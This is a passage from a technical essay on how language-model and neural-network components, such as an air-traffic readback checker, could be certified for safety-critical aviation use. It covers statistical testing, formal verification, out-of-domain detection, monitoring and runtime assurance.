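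The first row also assumes that the controller and the checker miss errors independently. But a clipped transmission is hard for both, just as some inputs are hard for separately written programs. To avoid this assumption, engineers would have to test the checker on errors that controllers had missed, which are ten times rarer. Collecting the recordings for the first row would then take more than three years.

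### Statistical certificates for language models

Researchers have started to apply similar statistics to language models and call the result certification, although no regulator takes part. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a set of prompts and sampling from it at random. The user also supplies a judge, which may be a simple text comparison or another model, to decide whether each answer is acceptable. The software uses the number of acceptable answers to calculate a range for the probability of an acceptable answer across the whole set.

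In the driving tests, a program chose the contents of a scene at random, a simulator drew it, and a model that accepts images answered a question about it. The models used greedy decoding, and each range below came from 200 samples at 95% confidence. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly about 83% of the time in clear weather (78% to 88%) and 6% of the time in heavy rain (3% to 10%). When asked in clear weather whether the car had to stop, Llava-1.5-7B answered correctly between 19% and 30% of the time. Both are small models from before 2025, so the numbers matter less than the method.

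The rain result depends on what the judge counts as a failure. The road was always clear, so the judge accepted only "yes", but in one of the published failures the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. A driving instructor might not call that a mistake. The sample is also small. By the same method, a model that answered all 200 questions correctly could still have a failure rate of up to 1.8%. A test of this size can easily expose a bad model, but it can't support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000. The result also covers only scenes the program can produce, in the proportions its author chose.

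Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether models would reveal email addresses when given random instructions to do so. For each prompt, a program called Beaver calculated upper and lower limits on the probability of a leak across every output the model could write. Across ten tests of 50 prompts each, the average range for the chance that Qwen-3, a model with 4 billion weights, would keep the address private was 52% to 76%. When the researchers instead judged one ordinary output per prompt, the range was 94% to 99%. Certificates for the same model can therefore differ widely, depending on whether they cover every possible output or only what the usual decoding produces.

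*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate in two stages. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the kinds of disturbance the system must withstand. The developer then tests the system with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the highest score the model gives to a wrong answer for each copy. It fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how often a score would cross a danger threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs.

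A fitted curve can give a very small probability from fairly few tests, because it extends beyond the scores that engineers have seen. The estimate is only as good as the assumption about the curve. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when the alterations are typing errors. In two such cases, the method still gave robustness estimates of 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. These errors are small for a robustness of 94%, but a million times too large for a claim of 10⁻⁹.

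The averaging step is another obstacle because it needs so many measurements. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that the true mean exceeds the average of n measurements between 0 and 1 by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, n has to be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Counting failure-free tests would take 4.6 billion tests, half a billion times fewer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative. They describe the procedure for an automatic braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour but report no measurements for it. The method also starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly. For a readback checker, it would estimate how often a small disturbance spoils a right answer, and engineers would have to add the errors that the checker makes without any disturbance.

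Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026) propose a broader scheme in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*. A certification authority lists checks on a model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its answers and whatever the application produces from them. It arranges these checks in a graph with alternative routes, because a model may behave acceptably in more than one way. A laboratory carries out the checks, and the authority issues a certificate if at least one complete route succeeds.

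One of their experiments tested a tool that selects the most relevant security checks from a list. The researchers shuffled the list and compared the selections made before and after. A score of 0 means the order made no difference, and 1 means the selections had nothing in common. Four open models averaged between 0.524 and 0.761, and all did worse with longer lists. For comparison, choosing ten items out of 100 at random would score 0.9 on average. The authority sets the highest score it will accept, and the certificate records the evidence.

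An average of this kind doesn't limit how often the tool gives a wrong answer. However, comparing two answers could save work on the readback checker. Two transmissions that agree still agree in reverse order, so engineers can swap them and check whether the verdict changes, without a human judge. This test would miss any exchange that the checker gets wrong in both orders.

### Proving a property of a neural network

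Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof about every input in a set. Many neural networks are built from units, called neurons, that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, whose output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Engineers want to prove that y, the sum of two neurons' outputs, never exceeds 1. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two limits shows only that y is at most 2. This quick method does not account for the fact that the neurons are never both active. Treating the cases separately gives the exact limit. If x is positive, y equals x, and if x is negative, y equals −x, so y is at most 1 either way.

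According to Levy and Perl, Katz and colleagues used this kind of exact reasoning to verify safety properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system. One such property might be that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is within a certain distance and closing. A program called an SMT solver searches for an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range checked, including those no test would have reached.

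These networks have about 300 neurons. Two cases for each neuron give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of them in groups, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Another exact method, which counts how often small disturbances change an answer, took hours on the ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

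### From small networks to language models

Language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Even a model with 3 billion weights has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Quick methods that pass limits from layer to layer lose precision at each layer, as in the example with two neurons. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that verification from the weights does not scale to modern language models, loses too much precision, and is impossible for outsiders when the weights are secret.

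The properties that earlier researchers proved about networks, including transformers, have been described as toy specifications. The usual one is local robustness, meaning that the answer to one input stays the same when its numerical representation moves slightly, or when words are replaced with others from a list. Such a proof could show that no listed synonym changes the checker's verdict on one recorded exchange. It would not show that the verdict was right, or prove anything about other exchanges.

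Beaver does work on models with 3 and 4 billion weights, but it proves a limit on the probability that the output for one fixed prompt breaks a rule. The rule must be one that, once broken, stays broken whatever text follows, such as never writing an email address. A checker that returns one word doesn't need this method, because its three scores already give the probability of every possible output.

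A proof about readbacks would ideally cover every exchange in which the pilot repeats the wrong level. Nobody has a mathematical description of that set, since it includes every way of saying a level. Littlewood and Strigini raised a similar difficulty about proofs in general. A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

### When can engineers check everything?

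If a task has few enough inputs, engineers can test all of them. For a deterministic checker, this amounts to a proof, and it covers rounding errors too, as long as the test uses the same arithmetic as the installed system. Whether this is feasible depends on the number of inputs and on whether a program can supply the right answers.

The free-text task is far too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 200 tokens. A fixed grammar allows far fewer. The 38 level instructions counted earlier give only 1,444 pairs of instruction and readback. If each transmission also contains one of 360 headings and one of 15 speeds, there are 205,200 possible instructions and about 42 billion pairs. At 1,000 pairs a second, checking them all would take 16 months. If pilots may phrase each of the three parts in six ways, checking would take 288 years.

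The same task is manageable with the two-stage checker described earlier, in which the model rewrites each transmission in a standard form and an ordinary program compares the results. The model then handles transmissions one at a time rather than in pairs. With six phrasings for each part, it has about 44 million transmissions to rewrite. Even at 100 a second, engineers could check them all in about five days. They would know every right answer in advance, because a program would generate each transmission from its standard form. They could verify the comparison program in the conventional way.

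Each additional phrasing adds to the number of transmissions to test, and callsigns would multiply that number again unless a separate program removed them first. A filter would have to reject every transmission outside the list. No test of the model would reveal errors in speech recognition.

As with the smaller grammar, however, a conventional program could do the same job. For phrases outside the grammar, where the model is useful, engineers have only evidence from a sample.

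## What happens when inputs differ from those tested?

A readback checker's test results apply only to radio traffic like that in the test. But people say things that no specification covers, especially in emergencies, when a missed error can do the most harm. Ordinary radio traffic also changes after approval as new procedures, names, accents, equipment and habits appear, even if the model stays frozen.

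### Speech that nobody planned for

Suppose a controller tells Northair 452 to descend to flight level one two zero, and the pilot answers, "Unable, smoke in the cabin, going down to one zero zero, request nearest airport". The pilot heard the instruction correctly but is refusing it and making a request, so the checker should return "unclear" even though the reply contains a different level. If the model was trained on recorded traffic, its training data contains few exchanges like this one, and its test set probably contains few as well.

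Even careful classifications of radio speech can leave out emergencies. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 ground-control transmissions from Singapore's Changi Airport into nine types of action, such as taxiing, holding and giving way, with no category for emergencies. A report of smoke would presumably count as "inform" or "unknown", both of which the scheme rates as low risk. That is reasonable for a study of routine ground movements, but engineers who built a test set from these categories could easily leave out emergency calls.

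Emergency calls also consist largely of ordinary words. "Smoke", "descending" and "one zero zero" may all appear in the training data, so that only the combination is new. In a 2022 ETH Zürich thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin asks whether a new combination of familiar features should count as unfamiliar even if the model handles it well.

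### How detectors work

A program cannot enforce a domain defined by meaning, so a detector instead scores how unfamiliar an input looks and flags it if the score passes a threshold. This is an imperfect test of whether the input is outside the domain. The detector may flag an odd but correct readback, or pass a reply in French if the model saw a lot of French during training.

The simplest signal is confidence, the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. Confidence can mislead because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three answers give the same probabilities as −4, −5 and −6, even though the lower scores may mean that none of the answers fits. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts each score z separately, giving 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 for the first set and 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002 for the second. These numbers are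 useful only if engineers trained the model with this function.

Another signal is an input's distance from the training data. Before it answers, a model converts each input into a long list of numbers, and similar inputs tend to produce similar lists. A detector can store the lists for the training exchanges and measure how far a new list is from its nearest neighbours. A common measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. For lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 0.04 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are 1 apart.

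Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use both signals in a readback monitor much like the worked example. They trained a small network to recognise correct, incorrect, incomplete and non-standard readbacks, with a separate sigmoid for each class. They also trained it to return 0.5 for every class on exchanges that were not readbacks. In use, the network labels an exchange "unknown" if it is too far from the training examples. This label and some similar exchanges then go into the prompt of a frozen language model, which makes the final decision.

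The system reached 91.05% accuracy in a test that included unknown exchanges. The recordings came from real Chinese air traffic but contained too few faulty readbacks, so the researchers created them by altering correct ones. The accuracy figure therefore depends partly on how closely the altered readbacks resemble pilots' real mistakes. It is also weak evidence of how the system would perform in emergencies, because the system had already been given examples of exchanges that were not readbacks.

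Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is higher when a text's tokens are less probable under a model. If each token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A rare callsign raises the perplexity of an otherwise ordinary readback, so some detectors instead compare the text's probability under a model fine-tuned on the domain with its probability under the original general model. The callsign is improbable under both, but standard phraseology is much more probable under the fine-tuned model.

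*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that many existing detectors assume a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, whereas a language model normally writes text. A checker with three allowed answers is effectively a classifier, so it can use these detectors. For models that write at length, *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each token as a classification and uses the resulting scores to find false statements.

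### How well they work on language models

Comparing two models works very well for detecting texts that differ greatly from the domain. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested this approach against their own method, which follows how a model's internal features change from layer to layer. Both methods used Gemma 2 models from 2024. The researchers set each detector to catch 95% of out-of-domain texts, then measured how many in-domain texts it wrongly flagged. When the domain was newsgroup posts and the other texts were film reviews or sentence pairs, comparing two models wrongly flagged at most 1.7% of the posts, and usually under 0.5%.

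Texts close to the domain were much harder to detect. When both groups came from the same dataset and differed only in topic or purpose, the lowest false-alarm rate on each test ranged from about 3% to 51%. With business news as the domain, for example, the technology stories that looked most familiar were about company earnings and acquisitions, which many readers would also call business news. Similarly close cases would often come up for a readback detector, since a question about a level and a readback of it may differ by one word.

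Engineers can also limit the false-alarm rate mathematically. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, do this by scoring n in-domain inputs for unfamiliarity in advance. A new input then gets the value

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

where k is the number of stored inputs with a score at least as high. If n is 999 and nine of them score that high, p is 0.01. A detector that flags every input with p below 0.05 will flag an in-domain input at most 5% of the time. The proof assumes that the stored inputs and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds once traffic changes. It also puts no limit on how many out-of-domain inputs the detector misses.

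Gupta and colleagues scored how unfamiliar a question was by switching off more and more of a model's neurons until its answer changed. They expected answers to unfamiliar questions to change sooner. They tested two medical models built on Llama 2, a model from 2023. A randomly chosen out-of-domain question scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen in-domain one 83% to 96% of the time. For one of the models, false alarms exceeded the limit at some of the higher thresholds. The researchers attribute this to stored inputs that did not represent the training data well enough.

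### What no detector can do

No method can perfectly detect out-of-domain inputs if the same input can come from inside or outside the domain, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes. This can easily happen with readbacks, because a speech recognition error can make a wrong level look right, and no detector that uses only transcripts can detect the error.

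Some dangerous exchanges may also look normal. Deng and colleagues mention the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, in which a crew mistook information about the departure sequence for permission to enter the runway. If a pilot repeats an instruction correctly but misunderstands it, "match" is the right answer, but the danger remains.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* also proves that detection is not always learnable, even when in-domain and out-of-domain inputs never overlap. Engineers have a finite number of in-domain examples and must guess where the domain ends between them. Unless they assume something about what lies outside the domain, they may never have enough examples to be sure. Detection is learnable in more settings under a weaker definition of learning, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case.

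*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems but finds that their conditions may not hold in some practical settings. It also works out when detection is learnable. Theory therefore doesn't rule out a useful readback detector. But an applicant would have to state the assumptions about out-of-domain inputs that the detector relies on, and it is hard to make such assumptions about emergencies.

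### One input in 10,000

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is out of domain, and the detector flags 95% of these but also 5% of in-domain exchanges. In a million exchanges, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that are out of domain and wrongly flag 49,995 of the 999,900 that are in domain, so only about one alarm in 527 would be correct.

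In general, if a fraction π of inputs is out of domain, d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, f would have to be about one in 10,500.

The table applies this formula to some of the lowest false-alarm rates that Shaheen and Mendelson measured, assuming the same rarity and 60 exchanges an hour.

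| Test | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | False alarms per hour | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts against pairs of sentences | 0.3% | 0.2 | 1 in 33 |
| The example above | 5% | 3 | 1 in 527 |
| Supported and unsupported requests to a dialogue system | 17% | 10 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 150 kinds of request against everything else | 48% | 29 | about 1 in 5,100 |

How much this matters depends on what a flag does. If it only makes the checker return "unclear", three false alarms an hour mean the controller has to judge three more readbacks an hour without help. If it sounds a warning that something unusual is happening, controllers will soon stop paying attention to it, because they will hear more than 500 false warnings for each genuine one, which comes about once a week.

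Engineers should therefore consider how rare out-of-domain inputs are when they choose a threshold. Deng and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The detector in the example scores 0.90. One that catches only 80% of out-of-domain inputs but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% scores about 0.80, so the first ranks higher by this measure. But in a million exchanges, the second detector would miss 15 more out-of-domain inputs and raise about 49,000 fewer false alarms. Engineers have to compare the harm from a miss with the harm from an interruption to decide which detector is better.

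A detector for out-of-domain inputs may be worth having even if it raises many false alarms, because rare inputs can cause most of the failures. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is out of domain, and the checker errs on half of those but on only one in-domain exchange in 100,000. Out-of-domain exchanges then add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, and in-domain exchanges add 10⁻⁵. Catching 95% of the out-of-domain exchanges cuts their contribution to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

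Verifying that detection rate on real traffic would take a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 5% of out-of-domain inputs, engineers need to test it on 59 independent ones without a miss. If one input in 10,000 is out of domain, a single sector would take more than 13 months to produce that many. Inputs from the same emergency may also not be independent. One aircraft with smoke in the cabin may produce a dozen unusual exchanges in a few minutes, and the detector may miss all of them for the same reason.

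### Deliberate attacks

These rates don't apply to attackers, because attackers choose their inputs. Someone who can try many inputs on a copy of the system can look for one that passes the detector and changes the verdict. If the checker is deterministic, an input that works once will keep working until somebody changes the system.

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for image classifiers that tests whether an answer is stable. The program makes many slightly altered copies of an image and counts how many get the same label. If too few do, it passes the case to a human expert. The threshold can differ between labels, so a similar test for readbacks could require more agreement for "match" than for "mismatch". But the researchers tuned the thresholds with known attacks, and a new attack could produce inputs that keep the wrong label even when slightly altered.

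### Traffic that changes after approval

A frozen deterministic model always gets the same exchanges wrong, but how often those exchanges occur can change. Its failure rate can therefore change too, as in the earlier example with only two exchanges.

Many ordinary events can change the checker's inputs. An airline with a new callsign may start flying through the sector, or a redesigned route may add place names that are new to the speech recognition software. Pilots may speak differently once they know that software is monitoring them. An update to the speech recognition software also changes the checker's input, even if everyone talks as before. The correct answers can change too, even when the transcripts stay the same. If a new rule required pilots to read back speeds, "match" would become the wrong answer for a readback that omitted the speed.

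Researchers have measured such losses in speech recognition for air traffic control. They usually report the word error rate, which is

(S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software replaces, leaves out and adds, and N is the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds many words.

In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025), Wee, Wong and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on 37 hours of radio speech with Southeast Asian accents. They compared it with untuned versions and with versions that others had tuned on recordings from the ATCO2 project. The test sets were Southeast Asian recordings, ATCO2 recordings, and ATCOSIM, a set of simulated exchanges with German, Swiss and French accents.

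| Model | Southeast Asian speech | ATCOSIM | ATCO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small, untuned | 122.6% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| Whisper Small, tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 9.8% | 51.1% | 57.4% |
| Whisper Small, tuned on ATCO2 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 42.5% |
| Whisper Large v3, untuned | 93.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Whisper Large v3, tuned on ATCO2 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 37.6% |

The model tuned on Southeast Asian speech made more than five times as many errors on the other two sets. If word errors were independent, it would transcribe a six-word instruction perfectly about 54% of the time on Southeast Asian speech, but 1% of the time on ATCOSIM. Real errors cluster, so both figures are probably too low, but a readback checker would still receive far worse transcripts on ATCOSIM.

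Not all of this loss comes from the change of accent. The ATCO2 recordings seem to be difficult for every model, since even the small model tuned on them had an error rate of 42.5%. Scoring methods also affect the results. *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026) reports an error rate of 63.3% for the untuned small model on ATCO2 data, while Wee and colleagues measured 96.4%. The two teams may have used different recordings, or different rules for whether "120" and "one two zero" count as the same, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

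Accuracy can also fall when a model moves from simulated to real speech. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers, cites a family of tuned Whisper models with an error rate of 1.19% on ATCOSIM (simulated speech) and 16.74% on ATCO2 (real radio speech). If an applicant tested a checker only on simulator recordings, it could appear far more accurate than it would be on the radio.

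Language models can be very sensitive to such transcription errors. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to identify the action in each transmission and its critical details, such as the callsign and taxiway. With clean transcripts, the model got everything right in 16% of cases. With transcripts from five untuned speech recognition models, that fell to 0%. Speech recognition tuned for the airport would probably have done better, but the result is a reason not to test a checker on transcripts that people have corrected.

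Medical text can cause similar drops in performance. Emde and colleagues' system did much worse on medical exam questions than on research questions, although the exam questions may also have been harder. Gupta and colleagues found that an eye-disease model mostly made up answers to questions outside its field, while a mental-health model tended to relate such questions to mental health.

### Monitoring and its delay

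Engineers can monitor a checker's inputs, its answers or its errors. Changes in the inputs are the quickest to detect, because nobody has to judge the answers. Suppose the detector flags 5% of exchanges at first, and a new accent raises this to 8%. To notice the increase with 90% probability, with a one in 1,000 chance of a false warning, engineers need about

n = [(3.09 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.28 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / 0.03]² ≈ 1,160

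exchanges, where 0.03 is the size of the increase. With 60 readbacks an hour, this takes about 19 hours.

However, this type of monitoring can't distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. An accent that the checker handles correctly may raise the same warning as one that it gets wrong, and a new rule about reading back speeds would raise no warning. Monitoring how often the checker returns "mismatch" has the same weakness, because a fall could mean that pilots are making fewer mistakes or that the checker is missing more of them.

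Somebody has to listen to the recordings to measure errors. In the earlier example, one readback in 100 was faulty, and the checker could miss at most one in 600 of the faulty ones. Suppose a change in traffic raises the checker's miss rate to one in 60, so that it misses an error about once every 100 hours. Staff listen to a random 5% of exchanges, which takes them a minute for every hour of traffic. They will find the first missed error after an average of 2,000 hours, or 83 days, and by then the checker will have missed about 20.

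One missed error doesn't prove that anything has changed, since the chance of finding one in 83 days at the old rate was about 10%. Staff could shorten the average delay to 100 hours by listening to every exchange, but this would take 20 minutes for each hour of traffic. Controllers may also provide faster warning. If they still listen to every readback, catch nine errors in ten, and report each one that the checker missed, the first report should come after about 111 hours. They would no longer provide this warning if they started to rely on the checker.

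After engineers find the problem, they can retrain the model, but they then have to repeat months of testing, and a regulator may also have to approve the update. Until this is done, they have to restrict the checker or switch it off.

Air traffic control centres can prepare for some changes in input. *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* describes converting speech into other accents and voices. Tuning the small Whisper model on artificial speech alone cut its error rate from 63.3% to 28.1%, compared with 22.7% after tuning on real recordings. A centre that expects a new airline could use this method before the first flight arrives, although it would need real recordings to confirm that it worked.

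### Abstention and limits on use

The obvious response to an unfamiliar input is for the checker to abstain and hand the case to a person or a safe default. This suits a readback checker because controllers already listen to readbacks. When the checker returns "unclear", the controller is no worse off than without it, provided the controller is still listening and the centre has not cut staff because of the checker.

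Abstention helps only when the system detects that it is needed, and the example detector misses five in every 100 out-of-domain inputs. Abstention also gives controllers the most work when they have the least time. In routine traffic, the checker might pass back three exchanges an hour. During an emergency, it might pass back nearly everything from the affected aircraft while the controller is also moving other aircraft out of its way. Controllers who have come to rely on the checker may not be ready to take over.

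The designers also have to decide how the system shows that it has abstained. If the checker is silent for both "match" and "unclear", a controller may think the checker has approved a readback it never judged. A sound for every "unclear" would be distracting. An unobtrusive mark beside the callsign would probably be better than either, but engineers would need to test it with controllers under a heavy workload.

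Tighter limits on use can keep some cases from reaching the model. A conventional program could switch the checker off for an aircraft whose pilot says "mayday" or selects the emergency code on the transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft to radar. This handles declared emergencies and is easy to verify. It doesn't help if the crew has not yet declared an emergency or the speech recognition software misses "mayday".

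Limits on place and time are also useful. Wee and colleagues' results support tuning and approving a system for one region, but an international airport will receive crews from other regions too. An approval could expire unless the applicant provides a fresh test sample, which would limit how long a slow change could go unnoticed. These limits define where the safety claim applies, but pilots can still say unexpected things, so the system needs a safe response to inputs the claim doesn't cover.

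### Would a broad model cope better?

Narrowing a model makes it easier to specify, but could also make it worse at handling unexpected inputs, and so more dangerous in cases the specification doesn't cover. A model trained only on routine readbacks has no examples of a pilot reporting smoke, whereas a broad model's training text probably included many accounts of emergencies.

Emde and colleagues' toy sorting experiment supports this argument, although it probably overstated the effect. Some results from speech recognition also support it. Wee and colleagues found that, of the two models tuned on ATCO2, the larger one made fewer errors on every test set, including the two it was not tuned for. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports that broad models transcribed 250 radio calls and identified the pilots' intentions significantly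 better when given information specific to the setting. Giving a broad model local information may therefore be an alternative to retraining it for each change.

The evidence against relying on breadth alone is at least as strong. Wee and colleagues found that untuned Whisper models did worse than tuned models of the same size on all three test sets, so even tuning on the wrong accent helped. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, but *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) notes that broad speech models can still lose accuracy in specialised settings. Fine-tuning on the domain can also make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

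Chang and colleagues tested eleven broad language models without tuning them. The best, GPT-5.1, got the action and every critical detail right in 42% of transmissions, even with clean transcripts, and the others did so in 9% to 26%. Newer models would probably do better. Some failures may also reflect disagreements about labels, since the models received definitions but no examples. Still, the transmissions covered routine ground movements, so the results give little reason to trust an untuned model in an emergency.

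But the tuned Whisper models were broad models before tuning, so these comparisons don't really set broad models against narrow ones. The tuned models' advantage outside their own region may come from combining both kinds of training. Tuning can also damage what a model has already learned. Wee and colleagues cite an Airbus system that made more errors on familiar accents after training on Chinese-accented speech. The most promising design therefore seems to be a broad model tuned on the task, then tested for what the tuning has damaged.

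Valentin proposes holding back some combinations of features from training and using them only for evaluation. Developers could test the argument about emergencies in the same way, by removing every exchange about smoke or low fuel from the tuning data and testing the model on those exchanges before and after tuning. If the untuned model returned "unclear" more reliably than the tuned one, narrowing would have made the checker less safe in those emergencies, even if it had improved accuracy on routine traffic.

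## Can a separate checker carry the safety argument?

Engineers use testing and proof to try to show that the language model itself is good enough. They can instead leave the model at a low assurance level, accept that it will sometimes be wrong, and certify a simpler component that blocks its unsafe outputs. Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. It works well when a program can recognise an unsafe output, which is difficult with readbacks.

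### How runtime assurance works

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains a draft of the industry standard of that name and traces the idea of runtime assurance to work on control systems by Seto and colleagues (1998) and Sha (2001). The published standard (ASTM, 2021) allows runtime assurance to be used instead of assurance during design or in combination with it.

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, give the example of one drone following another. The system works in four steps:

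1. The untrusted function, here an AI controller, proposes a speed for the drone that is following.
2. A runtime monitor measures the gap between the drones at regular intervals.
3. A switch passes the AI's commands to the motors while the gap is large enough, and disconnects the AI when it is not.
4. A trusted fallback then brakes until the drone is flying no faster than the leader's minimum speed.

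The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. If the drone can close the gap at 10 metres per second and brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to lose that speed. If the monitor checks once a second, the gap can shrink by another 10 metres before it reacts. So the monitor must switch to the fallback while the gap is still at least 35 metres more than the minimum.

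Slagel and colleagues at NASA proved that this pattern is safe under three conditions. The system must start in a safe state. Between two checks, the AI must be unable to cause harm or create a situation the fallback can't handle. Once the fallback takes over, it must keep the system safe. The proof treats the AI as a black box, except that it requires limits on what the AI can physically do, such as a maximum speed.

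Runtime assurance doesn't reduce the evidence required for the function as a whole. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. Engineers must also restrict operation to conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the fallback can deal with it.

The readback checker can already fall back to returning "unclear" so that the controller can ask the pilot to repeat the message. The difficult part is finding a monitor that can detect when "match" is wrong.

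### Replacing the model without a new safety case

If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and fallback, engineers can update the model without redoing the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this. The model must have no way to bypass the monitor. The guarantee must also cover every output the monitor would allow at a given moment, because a guarantee about one proposed output at a time is too weak if the model can try again.

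Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe outputs, and a model that produces only unsafe outputs is rerun until one passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. A model using greedy decoding would repeat the same output, so this problem arises when engineers use sampling or change the prompt after a rejection. They can avoid it by switching to the fallback after the first rejection.

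### A neural network with a list of its mistakes

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly strong version of this approach for aircraft collision avoidance. Designers of the ACAS X family of systems calculate the best advice for each combination of quantities such as distance, direction and speed, and store it in a table. Even a much reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, about eight times what a current flight management computer has. A neural network can store most of the advice in far less space, but it makes some mistakes.

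The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, correct these mistakes with a "safety net":

1. They train the network on every entry in the original table. There is no need to hold back test data, because the network only has to memorise a known list.
2. They run it on every entry and compare its advice with the original.
3. They store the entries it gets wrong, with the right advice, in a smaller lookup table.
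4. In use, the system checks the lookup table first and runs the network only if the situation isn't there.

They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises pilots on turning and one on climbing or descending. Sizes are in MiB (one MiB is about a million bytes).

| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
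| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Together, the network and the lookup table give the same advice as the original tables in all 38.6 million listed situations. A less accurate network needs a larger lookup table, but the combined system is still correct. On an ordinary desktop processor, each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average, and the real system needs only about one answer a second.

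The guarantee applies only to the listed situations, and the system rounds real measurements to the nearest one. The listed relative altitudes are 25 feet apart when the aircraft are nearly level with each other, but 1,000 feet apart at the edges of the range. The original tables interpolate between entries, so the safety net could give different advice from the tables in those gaps. In an earlier version, other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions, but under more restricted conditions.

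The turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions would take about 1.2 billion situations per network instead of 53,792, so their memory figures don't show how large a production system would be.

A safety net requires the network to be deterministic. If a rounding difference changed the network's answer in a situation it had got right during the check, the lookup table would not contain a correction.

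A safety net thus needs a finite list of inputs, the right answer for each, a network that always gives the same answer to the same input, and a safe way to match real inputs to the list. The two-stage readback checker described earlier could meet these conditions if a filter rejected everything except its 44 million listed transmissions. But the network would save nothing, because a conventional program could do the same job. Phrases outside the list can't be safely rounded to the nearest listed phrase, because changing one word can change the instruction, as with "descend one one zero" and "descend one two zero".

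### Outputs that a program can check

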